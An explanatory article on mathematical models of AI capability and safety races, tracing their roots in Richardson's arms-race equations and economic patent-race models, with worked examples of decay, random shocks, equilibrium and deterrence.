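# Random shocks and decay in models of AI capability and safety races

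## How a race model represents stocks, decay and chance

Models of AI capability and safety races describe mathematically how AI developers, whether companies or states, compete. Each developer divides its effort between making its systems more powerful and making them safer, and gains from being ahead of its rivals. Economists and political scientists use the models to study who ends up in front, how long a lead lasts, how hard each side works and how much danger the competition creates. Most of the mathematics comes from older work on arms races, which grew out of Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for rival military build-ups, and from the economics of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery first.

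In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In the same month Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked, in the unreviewed working paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

A developer's capability stock is the accumulated result of its past investment in making its AI more powerful. Its safety stock is the accumulated knowledge or protection that reduces the chance or harm of an accident. In some models these stocks can only grow. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race game where a company gains 1 unit of progress in a round of safe development and 1.5 in an unsafe round, and keeps all of it. In Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), a firm's knowledge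 decays at a constant rate, so its stock shrinks unless the firm keeps adding to it. Whether a model includes decay can determine whether an early lead is permanent or disappears within a few years.

### The law of motion

Write K for a developer's capability stock, I for what it adds by investing during a period, and ε for a random shock that averages zero. The stock then follows the rule

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) K(t) + I(t) + ε(t).

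Modellers call this rule a law of motion. The decay rate δ is the fraction of its stock that a developer loses each period if it invests nothing. In continuous time with no shock, the rule becomes dK/dt = I − δK, which is Doraszelski's equation with different symbols. A safety stock can follow the same rule with its own decay rate.

Leave out the shock for a moment and hold investment constant. The stock stops changing when new investment exactly replaces what decays, so that I = δK. This gives the steady state

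K* = I / δ.

A developer that invests 1 per period with δ = 0.1 can sustain a stock of 10. Its stock moves towards 10 whether it starts above or below that level. With δ = 0, any positive investment makes the stock grow for ever, so there is no steady state.

The lead is the leader's capability stock minus the follower's. If both invest the same amount, their investments cancel when one law of motion is subtracted from the other, and the lead after t periods is (1 − δ)^t times its original size. It halves every ln(1/2) / ln(1 − δ) periods, or roughly 0.69/δ when δ is small.

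Suppose two developers start with stocks of 10 and 8, each invests 1 per period, and the decay rate δ is 0.1. The leader is already at its steady state and stays at 10. The follower rises to 8.2 after one period, 8.38 after two and about 9.30 after ten, which shrinks the lead from 2 to about 0.70. The lead halves about every 6.6 periods. If δ were 0, the developers would reach 20 and 18 after ten periods, and the lead would still be 2.

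Decay removes only the part of a lead that comes from an earlier head start. If δ = 0.1 and the leader invests 1.2 per period while the follower invests 1, the lead tends to 0.2/0.1 = 2 and stays there as long as the leader keeps investing the extra 0.2. Without decay, the same extra investment would widen the lead every period without limit. Whether a lead fades also depends on how it is measured. With δ = 0 and equal investment, the absolute gap stays at 2, but the leader's advantage falls from 25% of the follower's stock to 11%. If the prize depends on the ratio of the two stocks rather than the difference, the leader's advantage therefore fades even without decay.

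### Forgetting, obsolescence and spillovers

Modellers use the word "decay" for quite different processes, and it is not always clear from the equations which one they mean. The most literal case is a stock that shrinks. Doraszelski's example is organisational forgetting, in which a firm loses some of its experience when workers leave. He also offers a second reading of the same equation, in which the stock is the number of experiments still in progress and δ is the rate at which their results come in, not a rate of forgetting. A result about "depreciating knowledge" can therefore actually be about unfinished experiments.

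Obsolescence is a stock's loss of usefulness as the technology around it advances. The classic measurement is in Caballero and Jaffe's *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (1993), which followed the citations in a sample of 12,592 American patents back to 1900 to estimate how fast old ideas stop contributing to new ones. The rate averaged about 7% a year over the century, a half-life of about nine and a half years, and rose from about 3% at the start of the century to 10–12% in 1990. The paper separately estimated a second form of obsolescence, the commercial value a firm loses when rivals bring out better products, at about 4% a year on average and about 25% in drugs. These figures are for patented inventions in general, and applying either rate to AI models would be speculative.

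Caballero and Jaffe's finding about the cause of obsolescence is more useful to a race modeller than their rates. Old ideas lost their usefulness as new ideas appeared, rather than as years passed. When Caballero and Jaffe measured decay by the number of new ideas instead of by years, the squared errors of their fit fell by about 30%. In a race, this makes δ depend on the speed of the race. Suppose that δ equals 0.05 times the two developers' combined investment. When each invests 1, δ is 0.1 and each can sustain a stock of 10. When each invests 2, δ doubles to 0.2, so the sustainable stock is still 10, but the half-life of a lead drops from 6.6 periods to 3.1. With a constant δ, doubling investment would have doubled both stocks.

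Safety can also become obsolete, at a rate that depends on the measure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. The defender's ability to detect attacks loses value as the attacker's capability grows, and must be rebuilt each time. If the defender instead removes a dangerous function from a system, that protection holds however capable the attacker becomes. A model with a single decay rate for "safety" averages over measures that lose value and measures that last.

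Finally, a lead can shrink without either stock losing anything if knowledge passes from the leader to the follower, which is called a spillover. Caballero and Jaffe found that patented ideas spread quickly, with an average lag of between one and two years. The earlier example of developers at 10 and 8 shows how a spillover differs from decay if δ is zero and the follower absorbs a tenth of the gap each period on top of its own investment.

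| After ten periods | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay, no spillover | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Each stock decays by 10% a period | 10 | 9.30 | 0.70 |
| Follower absorbs 10% of the gap a period | 20 | 19.30 | 0.70 |

The lead is the same in the last two cases, but the technology is twice as powerful in one as in the other. If danger grows with capability, that level of power matters most. The incentives also differ, because a follower can gain by waiting for the leader to advance when there are spillovers, but not when there is only decay.

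### Where chance enters

The shock ε in the law of motion stands for continuous noise, meaning small random changes at every moment. In continuous time, modellers usually represent it as Brownian motion, a path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Suppose each of the two developers receives an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 per period. The shocks average zero, so the average lead after ten periods is still about 0.70 with decay and 2 without. Each period, the shocks add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the variance of the lead, while decay multiplies the existing variance by 0.9² = 0.81. With decay, the variance therefore levels off at 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, which is a standard deviation of about 1.6. Without decay, the lead is a random walk, and its standard deviation grows without limit, reaching about 2.2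 after ten periods and 7.1 after a hundred.

With normally distributed shocks, the developer that began behind has about a 32% chance of leading after ten periods if stocks decay, and about a 19% chance if they do not. Decay therefore makes early overtaking more likely, but it also keeps gaps small, because gains from lucky shocks fade with the rest of the stock. Without decay those gains are permanent, so two equally able developers who invest equally can drift very far apart.

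Because this noise leaves the average lead unchanged, it changes a prediction only where an outcome depends nonlinearly on the lead, as when whoever is in front takes the whole prize. A model may also include a noise term that does not affect its results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when to deploy advanced AI, represents technological uncertainty with a random process but derives its conditions for deployment by comparing fixed payoffs to the leader and the follower. Noise can also apply to something other than the stocks. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, applies it to demand for two firms' output, so the value of their capital fluctuates but the capital itself does not.

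A breakthrough is a sudden upward jump in capability, or a discovery that ends the race. Modellers describe its timing with a hazard: the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Doraszelski's race a firm's hazard of making the discovery is

h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current research effort, z is its knowledge stock, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each of them counts. If γ is zero, only today's effort matters and the stock is useless. Economists call such a race memoryless.

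The step from a hazard to a probability is the same for every random event in these models. Over a short interval dt, the chance that nothing happens is 1 − h dt. Multiplying these chances over all the short intervals up to time t gives the survival formula

probability of no event by time t = exp(−∫ h(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

A constant hazard of 0.05 and a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each period both leave a 61% chance of no event after ten periods, because both have an integral of 0.5 over that time. The chance of then getting through the next ten periods is again 61% under the constant hazard, but only 22% under the rising one. When several events could end the race, their hazards add. Doraszelski uses the sum of the two firms' hazards to calculate the probability that the race is over. If a discovery happens at a given moment, the probability that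 a particular firm made it is that firm's hazard divided by the sum.

A setback, the opposite of a breakthrough, is a random event that destroys part of a stock or halts its growth while the race continues. On average, random losses act like a higher decay rate δ. But unlike ordinary decay, they happen all at once and often affect only one developer, so a single setback can reverse a lead that steady decay would only have narrowed.

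A disaster ends the race and destroys the payoffs of one participant or of all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms face the same hazard, which depends on how far the more capable firm's AI exceeds a safety threshold. Capability is the sum of past development speeds and never decays. They weight each firm's profit at time t by the probability that no disaster has happened by then, as well as by the usual discount for delay, so a constant hazard of 5% a year has the same effect on a firm's plans as raising its annual discount rate by five percentage points. A hazard that nobody can influence, if anything, makes the distant future count for less, so a firm has reason to hold back only when its own choices change the hazard.

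In other models, a random draw decides the outcome and no hazard builds up over time. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Each company then faces a draw based on how often it chose unsafe development, and a company that fails loses everything it has earned, including the prize. This risk is private, whereas the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model is shared. That difference alone changes the incentives, because a shared disaster also harms a developer that was careful. In the 2026 working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms split limited resources between speed and safety. The winner and the outcome for everyone else are both random, with speed raising a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence and safety lowering the risk of doom.

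### Equilibrium, and why responses matter

So far, both developers have invested 1 per period whatever happened. Real developers choose how much to invest, and the best choice depends on what the rival does. The standard way to model this is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The predicted outcome depends on which strategies the model allows.

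In an open-loop strategy, a player fixes its whole investment path at the start. In Steg's setting, the path may respond to the random state of the market but not to how much capital the rival builds. He compares the result to a one-shot contest in which each firm picks an entire path instead of a single quantity. One objection is that open-loop strategies aren't credible. If a rival departs from the expected path, the player must stick to a plan that may no longer be good, and there is little reason to think a real firm would do so.

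Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. Markov perfect equilibrium also requires strategies to depend only on the current stocks and whatever else still affects payoffs. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, the standard treatment, Maskin and Tirole (2001) summarise the idea as "bygones are bygones". A developer with a stock of 10 facing a rival with 8 behaves the same way whether the rival climbed to 8 or fell to it. The restriction reduces the number of possible equilibria and makes the effect of the stocks easy to see. It also rules out cooperation by threat of punishment, since a player who ignores history cannot punish a broken promise that did not affect the stocks. Fudenberg and Koh study the wider class of subgame-perfect equilibria alongside the Markov ones, which seems the right precaution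 for a race in which the open question is whether rivals can restrain each other.

Adding investment responses to the worked example shows how they affect a lead. Let ρ be the leader's extra investment over the follower's, per unit of lead. The lead then multiplies each period by 1 − δ + ρ. With δ = 0.1 and no response, a lead of 2 falls to 0.70 after ten periods. If the follower invests more than the leader when behind, so that ρ = −0.1, the lead falls to 0.21. If the leader invests more, so that ρ = 0.1, the extra investment offsets decay and the lead stays at 2. At ρ = 0.15 it grows to about 3.3. Whether the lead grows or shrinks therefore depends on ρ as well as δ, and the equilibrium determines ρ.

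Decay can also have no effect on firms' behavior. In the memoryless version of Doraszelski's race, the stock does not influence who makes the discovery, so it does not affect payoffs, and both firms' efforts are constant whatever the decay rate δ. Decay affects strategy only when the stock affects payoffs and the players respond to it.

How much firms build depends partly on whether each responds to its rival's investment by investing less or more. Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, found that a firm invests less when its rival has more capacity. Each firm therefore has a reason to build early to deter the other from investing, and both end up with larger steady-state stocks than they would have under plans fixed in advance. Steg found equilibria in which extra investment by one firm leads its rival to invest more, and the prospect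 of that reaction holds both back. His model has a range of Markov perfect equilibria, from moderate restraint to a race so intense that investment earns nothing beyond its cost, so the equilibrium concept alone does not give a single prediction.

Heavy decay can intensify a race, even though it makes any advantage short-lived. Besanko and Doraszelski (2004), in *Capacity Dynamics and Endogenous Asymmetries in Firm Size*, found this for firms that compete on price. When capacity depreciates fast, their industry moves towards one dominant firm and one small one, after something like a race to build capacity first. Lu, Satterthwaite and their co-authors (2010) studied capacity that firms must add or remove in large lumps, and also found that high depreciation tends to promote such races. A plausible reason is that the loser soon shrinks as its capacity wears out, which leaves the winner with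 less competition and makes winning worth more. These are models of factories and prices, and AI developers may well behave differently. But they show that a high δ can drive two competitors apart in equilibrium, even though it would pull their stocks together if both invested equally.

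## Arms races with fatigue and random breakthroughs, 1960 to 1999

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published them in 1919, but they reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*. They describe two hostile countries whose levels of arms, x and y, change over time:

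dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the model's three terms. Each country builds arms faster the more its rival has, at a rate k or l. It builds more slowly the more it already has, at a rate a or b, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which push a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

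The first equation has the same form as dK/dt = I − δK, with ky + g as investment and a as the decay rate. But by fatigue Richardson meant that military spending exhausts a country and so holds back further growth, not that weapons deteriorate. Smith interprets the term in two other ways, as the speed at which a country adjusts towards the level of arms it wants and as bureaucratic inertia. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, attribute the restraint to cost and suggest that it works over the lifetime of a national parliament. With a five-year parliament, a would be 0.2 per year, however long the weapons last. Some AI race models use Richardson's form, so their decay term is ambiguous in the same way.

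It is also unclear whether x is a stock. Richardson tested the model on the yearly military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which is a flow. *A time-integrated Richardson model* (2001) instead uses cumulative defence spending, which is closer to a capability stock.

### When the race settles

Suppose country B adds one unit of arms and keeps it. Country A's stock stops changing when ax = ky + g, so A ends up with k/a more units than before. B responds to those with l/b units for each one, and so on. Every full round of responses multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If that number is below 1, the responses die out. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. The race therefore settles only if

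ab > kl,

meaning that the product of the fatigue terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms. Country A's stock is then (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and the corresponding expression for B is (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). Grievances affect where the race settles but not whether it does.

Now let the two countries be identical, with a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1. The condition reduces to a > k, and each side settles at g/(a − k) = 2. Adding the two equations gives the path of the total, and subtracting them gives the path of the lead:

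d(x + y)/dt = −(a − k)(x + y) + 2g

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + k)(x − y).

When a shock gives one country an extra unit, the effect on the lead therefore decays at rate a + k = 1.5, with a half-life of about 0.46. The effect on the total decays more slowly, at rate a − k = 0.5, with a half-life of about 1.39.

| Time since the shock | Country A | Country B | Lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
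| 1 | 2.41 | 2.19 | 0.22 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 2.16 | 0.05 | 4.37 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.00 | 4.14 |

If neither country reacted to the other, the lead and the extra arms would both have a half-life of 0.69. Rivalry closes the lead faster because B builds up in response to A. It also makes the escalation last longer, because B's new weapons give A a reason to keep its own. Over time, the shock causes twice as much extra armament in total as it would without reaction. In the earlier example of investment responses, ρ was the leader's extra investment per unit of lead. Richardson's model has ρ = −k, so the country in front always invests less than its pursuer.

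If a falls below k, both countries' arms keep growing while the gap between them shrinks. With a = 1 and k = 1.5, countries that start with no arms have about 22 units each at time 5 and about 295 each at time 10. Any lead one has over the other halves every 0.28 units of time, faster than before. An observer who watched only the gap would see two well-matched rivals and think the race was calm.

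Goodwill does not necessarily prevent this. If g is −1 instead of 1, there is again an equilibrium with both countries at 2, but it is unstable. If both start slightly above 2, their arms grow without limit, and if both start slightly below, they disarm to zero. A small random shock can then determine which happens.

More rivals also make a race harder to stabilise. Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable race even if every pair among them would be stable. Adding a third identical country to the worked example puts it exactly on the border between stability and instability. Each country then reacts to two rivals, so the total returns to its old level at rate a − 2k = 0, meaning it never returns. The three countries' arms grow steadily for ever, although any one country's lead over another still fades at rate 1.5.

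### Noise in the level and noise in the lead

Richardson's equations are deterministic. *A Stochastic Analog to the Richardson's Arms Race Model* (Fricks, 1999) presents a random version of them, built as a birth-death process, in which a quantity moves up or down by single steps at random times. The mean of this process behaves like the original model, as one would expect from linear equations.

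The spread around the average is more informative. Suppose each country receives independent continuous noise of variance σ² per unit of time. In the identical case with a > k, the variance of the lead levels off at σ²/(a + k) and the variance of the total at σ²/(a − k). With the numbers above, the total's variance is three times the lead's. As k approaches a, the variance of the total grows without limit, while the variance of the lead falls towards σ²/(2a). So if war becomes likely once arms pass some level, noise makes war more likely when the race is close to instability, and the size of the lead does not indicate this risk.

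### Countries that choose

The countries in Richardson's model do not make decisions. Smith quotes Richardson as saying that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An obvious objection is that governments do think, at least about what weapons cost and what the rival will do next.

In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) model countries that each divide their national product between consumption and weapons to maximise their discounted utility over time. A country's weapons stock M follows dM/dt = Z − βM, where Z is investment and the decay term βM is the cost of maintaining the stock. An equilibrium exists if each extra weapon adds less to a country's defence than the one before.

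Whether the race reaches that equilibrium depends on how far ahead the countries look. Brito and Intriligator report that the equilibrium is stable when both countries are myopic, as in Richardson's model, but may not be if each uses the rival's current stock and its rate of change to forecast future stocks. The worked example suggests why. If each country reacts to the stock its rival would have τ units of time from now on the present trend, every unit of speed in the rival's build-up adds kτ units to the speed of its own. With k = 0.5, forecasting more than two units of time ahead makes kτ greater than 1, and the two build-ups accelerate each other. Forecasting can therefore destabilise a race that would be stable if both countries were myopic.

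Their paper also includes chance in the war itself. Missiles take time to arrive, and an attacker does not know whether a given silo is already empty. As the defender fires more missiles, a strike on its silos becomes less likely to destroy a missile. An attacker that targets both silos and cities therefore begins with silos and switches once to cities. The governments use the predicted results of such a war to value their peacetime stocks. Brito and Intriligator find that an equilibrium still exists, and that it is stable when each side takes the other's stock as given. The uncertainty affects the value of a weapon, but the stock accumulates and decays without randomness.

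### A stable race and a safe one

An arms race that settles is not necessarily safe, because the equations do not include a decision to attack. Richardson thought that runaway growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a model of a missile war to ask which combinations of missile stocks would deter an attack. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) plot the answer on a graph whose axes show the damage each country can inflict on the other. Each country has a threshold of damage above which it will not start a war, and a lower one below which it still regards war as an option. When both can inflict only a little damage, neither deters the other, and each may be tempted to strike first. When only one can inflict unacceptable damage,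 peace depends on that country's restraint. When both can, they are in what Intriligator and Brito call the cone of mutual deterrence.

Two equally armed countries can therefore be in great danger at a low level of arms and fairly safe at a high one. Intriligator and Brito conclude that an arms race can lead to peace and disarmament can lead to war, depending on how many weapons each country starts and ends with. Countries on their way to the cone may also have to pass through regions where deterrence fails. Kugler and Zagare report Intriligator and Brito's estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union reached the cone only around 1974.

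Large stocks also protect against sudden changes in technology. Suppose a country needs 1.5 working weapons to deter its rival, and the rival discovers a defence that stops 40% of them. A stock of 2 falls to 1.2 and no longer deters, while a stock of 10 falls to 6 and still does. Intriligator and Brito claim that the build-up of the 1960s and 1970s gave the superpowers this protection. They also find that a race in the quality of weapons can make a crisis less stable. A low equilibrium that passes Richardson's test may thus be the easiest for a breakthrough to upset.

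The model does not easily explain the years before 1974, under which deterrence was incomplete by the model's standards and yet no nuclear war took place. Kugler and Zagare consider the argument that the United States was satisfied with the existing order and had no wish to attack. They reply that this cannot account for why the Soviet Union did not attack China while China was still building its arsenal, which leaves luck as the most convincing explanation. By the survival formula, a constant 2% annual hazard of war would still have given a 61% chance of no war in the 25 years before 1974, so the absence of war is weak evidence that the hazard was low.

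Kugler and Zagare draw on research that links major wars to near-equality of power, especially when a dissatisfied challenger is overtaking the dominant state. Even in that research, only about half of the recorded overtakings among major powers led to a major war. Thomas Mayer kept Intriligator and Brito's general framework but changed the conditions for deterrence and attack, and in some cases reached different conclusions about arms races and war. In their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986), Intriligator and Brito accept that changing the assumptions can change the results dramatically. The claim that more weapons bring safety therefore depends on assumed thresholds that nobody can observe directly.

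### Can anyone measure the reaction?

Richardson thought the exponential growth of military spending before 1914 supported his model. But the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for orders, or from both countries reacting to a third. Economists call it an identification problem when different causes could produce the same data.

If the two countries are identical, the lead could in principle help to estimate k and a separately. The total grows at rate k − a, so it gives only the difference between them, but the lead closes at rate k + a. If these rates are 0.5 and 2.5, k must be 1.5 and a must be 1. In practice two countries are never identical, and Smith describes how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of exchange rate, the measure of arms and the other variables in the equation. Spending is also an imperfect measure of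 capability, because some countries get more for their money.

*Arms Race Modeling* applies statistical tests of causality to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly regard as arms race rivals. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. Smith, who has surveyed this research, finds only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship between their spending seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. This is a serious problem for predicting how long a lead will last, because the prediction depends on a and k remaining constant.

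Technology may be one reason why they do not. Smith reports a 1999 argument by Brito and Intriligator that new military technologies bring increasing returns, so an extra investment is worth more to a country that has already invested a lot. Richardson's model implicitly assumes constant or declining returns. With increasing returns, a race can have several equilibria, and arms control might move the countries from a high one to a low one. The dominant country also tends to become more dominant in its chosen technology, which gives weaker opponents a reason to look for other ways to fight.

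### When the prize is a new weapon

Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, examines competition to invent better weapons rather than to build more of them. The leading example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Koubi argues that if it had succeeded, it might have greatly devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Such a breakthrough would have acted as a sudden obsolescence shock to the other side, even though its missiles remained intact.

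Koubi cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military expenditure in the early 1980s, but about 80% of its military research and development. Between 1981 and 1987 the American defence budget rose by 38% in real terms, while its research component doubled from $20.97 billion to $41.96 billion. These figures show that research had become a major part of the rivalry, but not whether a country tries harder when it is ahead or behind.

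*Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) models a race to develop a new weapon. In the model, countries devote more resources to the race when they are level. When one is ahead, it devotes more resources than the laggard, and both increase their efforts if the laggard catches up.

Such a pattern can arise when progress is random. In a small example, two states each need two breakthroughs to complete a weapon. The first to finish gets a prize worth 1 and the other gets nothing. A state's effort u reduces its payoff by u²/2 per unit of time and gives it a hazard rate of u for its next breakthrough. Payoffs are not discounted, and breakthroughs are never lost. Because the derivative of u²/2 is u, each state sets u equal to the amount by which a breakthrough would raise its expected payoff.

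In the last stage, both states are one step from the end. Each has an expected payoff V and a hazard rate u = 1 − V. Their combined hazard rate is 2u, so the stage lasts 1/(2u) on average and lowers each state's expected payoff by u/4. Each has an even chance of winning, so V = 1/2 − u/4, which gives u = 2/3 and V = 1/3. Working backwards in the same way gives the values for the earlier stages.

| Position | Effort | Expected payoff |
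|---|---|---|
| No breakthroughs yet | 0.36 each | 0.26 each |
| One state is a step ahead | Leader 0.38, laggard 0.25 | Leader 0.62, laggard 0.08 |
| Both have made one breakthrough | 0.67 each | 0.33 each |

The first breakthrough barely changes the leader's effort but cuts the laggard's by about 30%. One more success would raise the leader's payoff from 0.62 to 1, while a success for the laggard would only restore an even contest, which is worth 0.33 because both sides would then exert so much effort. If the laggard catches up, total effort more than doubles, from 0.63 to 1.33.

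This reverses Richardson's prediction that the follower responds to a gap by building faster than the leader, which closes it. In the research race, the follower is discouraged and the leader presses on. With equal efforts, a state one step ahead would win 75% of the time, but with the efforts in the table it wins about 80%. Chance decides who gets ahead, and the difference in effort then makes the lead more likely to last. This result depends on the prize, however. If the loser faced conquest and could delay it by spending more, it might have good reason to make its greatest effort when behind.

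Koubi also finds that treaties to restrict research are possible only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. In the small example, a deal to stop and share the prize equally would give each state 0.5, well above the 0.26 it expects at the start. Once one state is a step ahead, it expects 0.62 and would refuse. If the laggard caught up, though, both would expect 0.33 and would again prefer an equal split, so the example does not reproduce Koubi's stricter conclusion. The example still shows why the timing of a random discovery can matter for an agreement, even when the two states are equally able and start level.

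## Research races from memoryless discovery to depreciating knowledge, 1979 to 2010

Koubi adapted her model of a military race from economists' models of patent races. The earliest of these, by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum (1981, 1982), were memoryless. A firm that had worked for ten years was no more likely to make a discovery the next day than a newcomer was, so no firm could build a lead.

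### Discovery without memory

A small example shows how firms behave in such a race. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. A firm that exerts effort u has a hazard of u per year and pays u²/2 per year. Both discount the future at 10% a year. Let V be the value to a firm of being in the race. A discovery would raise its payoff from V to 1, so the firm sets u = 1 − V. With both firms doing the same, V must also satisfy

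(0.1 + 2u) V = u − u²/2.

The solution is u ≈ 0.70 and V ≈ 0.30. A firm with no rival would choose an effort of 0.36. Rivalry nearly doubles each firm's effort because a firm that goes slowly risks losing the prize. The average wait for the discovery falls from about 2.8 years to 0.7. Lee and Wilde also found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals. Loury, who had firms pay for all their research at the start, found that each firm does less when it has more rivals.

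These equations do not change over time. If neither firm has succeeded after five years, the expected wait is still 0.7 years and both firms still exert an effort of 0.70. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that this is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. It also makes no difference whether firms fix their plans at the start or adjust them along the way, because their situation stays the same until one of them succeeds.

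A memoryless race can be read as one in which knowledge never mattered, or as one in which knowledge matters but decays at once. Suppose a firm's knowledge stock z follows dz/dt = u − δz, where u is its research effort, and its hazard of discovery is δz, so that only accumulated knowledge produces discoveries. The hazard is then a weighted average of the firm's past efforts, with weights that fall at rate δ going back in time. If the firm stops all research, its hazard halves in 3.5 years when δ is 0.2 per year, in about four months when δ is 2, and in five days when δ is 50. As δ rises without limit, the hazard becomes u, which is the memoryless model. A modeller who adopts the memoryless hazard for convenience therefore makes an extreme assumption about decay, even if the equations don't include δ.

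### When a small head start decides the race

Fudenberg and colleagues assumed the opposite extreme, that a firm keeps all its experience. In their first model, experience is the total time a firm has spent on research, and the hazard rises with it. Firms can only stay in at a fixed level of effort or drop out permanently. The prize is large enough to make research worthwhile for one firm, but not for two that both continue to the end.

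Suppose the prize is 5, research costs 1 a year, each year of experience adds 0.1 to the hazard, and nobody discounts the future. A lone firm makes the discovery after about four years on average and expects a profit of 1.04. Two firms that start together and never quit each expect to lose 0.30. If one firm has a head start of 0.1 years, or about five weeks, the second firm drops out immediately in equilibrium, even though it would have a 49% chance of winning if it joined and stayed.

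A firm's prospects improve as it gains experience, and after some time it expects to profit from staying in the race even if its rival stays too. If both firms carried on, the leader would reach that point about eleven weeks after the follower entered, and the follower after about eighteen. From week eleven the leader could not be driven out, so the follower would quit because it would still expect a loss. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower never starts paying for research it would later abandon. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small number.

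Preemption depends on whether the follower can overtake the leader. Proportional decay narrows the gap in experience between the two firms but does not reverse it, so the leader would still break even first, provided that experience could reach that level at all.

In a second model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start work on the final one, and a follower can leapfrog its rival if it happens to make the preliminary invention first. For example, the preliminary stage might have a hazard of 0.25 and a cost of 1.5 a year, and the final stage a hazard of 0.5 and a cost of 1, with a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 10%. A firm alone in the final stage then has an expected payoff of (0.5 × 10 − 1)/(0.1 + 0.5), or 6.67. If a second firm joined it, each would expect 3.64. For a firm still in the preliminary stage, research would therefore bring an expected gain of only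 0.25 × 3.64, or 0.91 a year, against a cost of 1.5, so it quits as soon as its rival makes the preliminary invention.

Both firms compete until one makes the preliminary invention. Each has a 0.25 hazard of gaining 6.67, worth 1.67 a year, which exceeds the cost. Each expects a profit of 0.28 from competing until then, but would expect to lose 0.38 if neither ever quit. Leapfrogging has to be a real possibility at the time. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the preliminary hazard rises with experience, the follower may quit at once, compete for a limited time or keep going until the leader completes the first stage early enough, depending on the parameters.

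A follower can also leapfrog the leader if firms can vary their effort but see their rivals' progress only after a delay, because the follower can work hard and overtake before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, the outcome returns to ε-preemption. Better monitoring therefore protects the leader in this model.

Harris and Vickers (1985) also found that a slight advantage settles a race in which progress is certain. In their 1987 model, progress is random and the follower no longer has to give up, but it works less than the leader and tends to fall further behind, as the laggard does in Koubi's race. Economists call this pattern increasing dominance. It arises partly because a firm one step from the prize gains more from its next success than a firm two steps away. Firms would therefore speed up as they approach the finish even without rivals. Within a step, however, these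 models are still memoryless, so a firm that has worked on its current step for five years is in the same position as a firm that began it yesterday.

### A stock that helps to win

Doraszelski wanted a model in which a firm's position changed continuously with its past work. His two firms have knowledge stocks z₁ and z₂ and efforts u₁ and u₂. For the first firm,

dz₁/dt = u₁ − δz₁

h₁ = λu₁ + γz₁^ψ

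c(u₁) = u₁^η / η.

The first two equations are the law of motion and the hazard described earlier. The third is the cost of effort. Because η is greater than 1, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The winner receives P and the loser receives L, which may be positive because the loser can imitate the discovery.

*An R&D Race with Learning and Forgetting* (Doraszelski 2001), a preliminary version of the paper, calls the stages in earlier race models "mere labels". Passing a stage brought a firm closer to the end but did not improve its chance of completing the next one. In the new model, a firm's accumulated knowledge adds directly to its chance of discovery. With λ = γ = ψ = 1, a firm with a knowledge stock of 0.5 has a hazard rate of 0.5 even if it does no research today.

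Let V(z₁, z₂) be the value of the race to the first firm. In equilibrium it satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the return the firm requires on the value of the race equal to everything it expects to gain or lose over the next instant:

rV = h₁(P − V) + h₂(L − V) − c(u₁) + V₁ dz₁/dt + V₂ dz₂/dt.

Here r is the interest rate, and V₁ and V₂ are the increases in V from a small increase in each firm's stock. The first two terms are the gain from winning and the loss from being beaten, each multiplied by its hazard. The last two are the effects of changes in the stocks. When η = 2, the best effort is

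u₁ = λ(P − V) + V₁.

Research might produce the discovery now, which would raise the firm's payoff from V to P, and it also adds to a stock of knowledge that may produce the discovery later.

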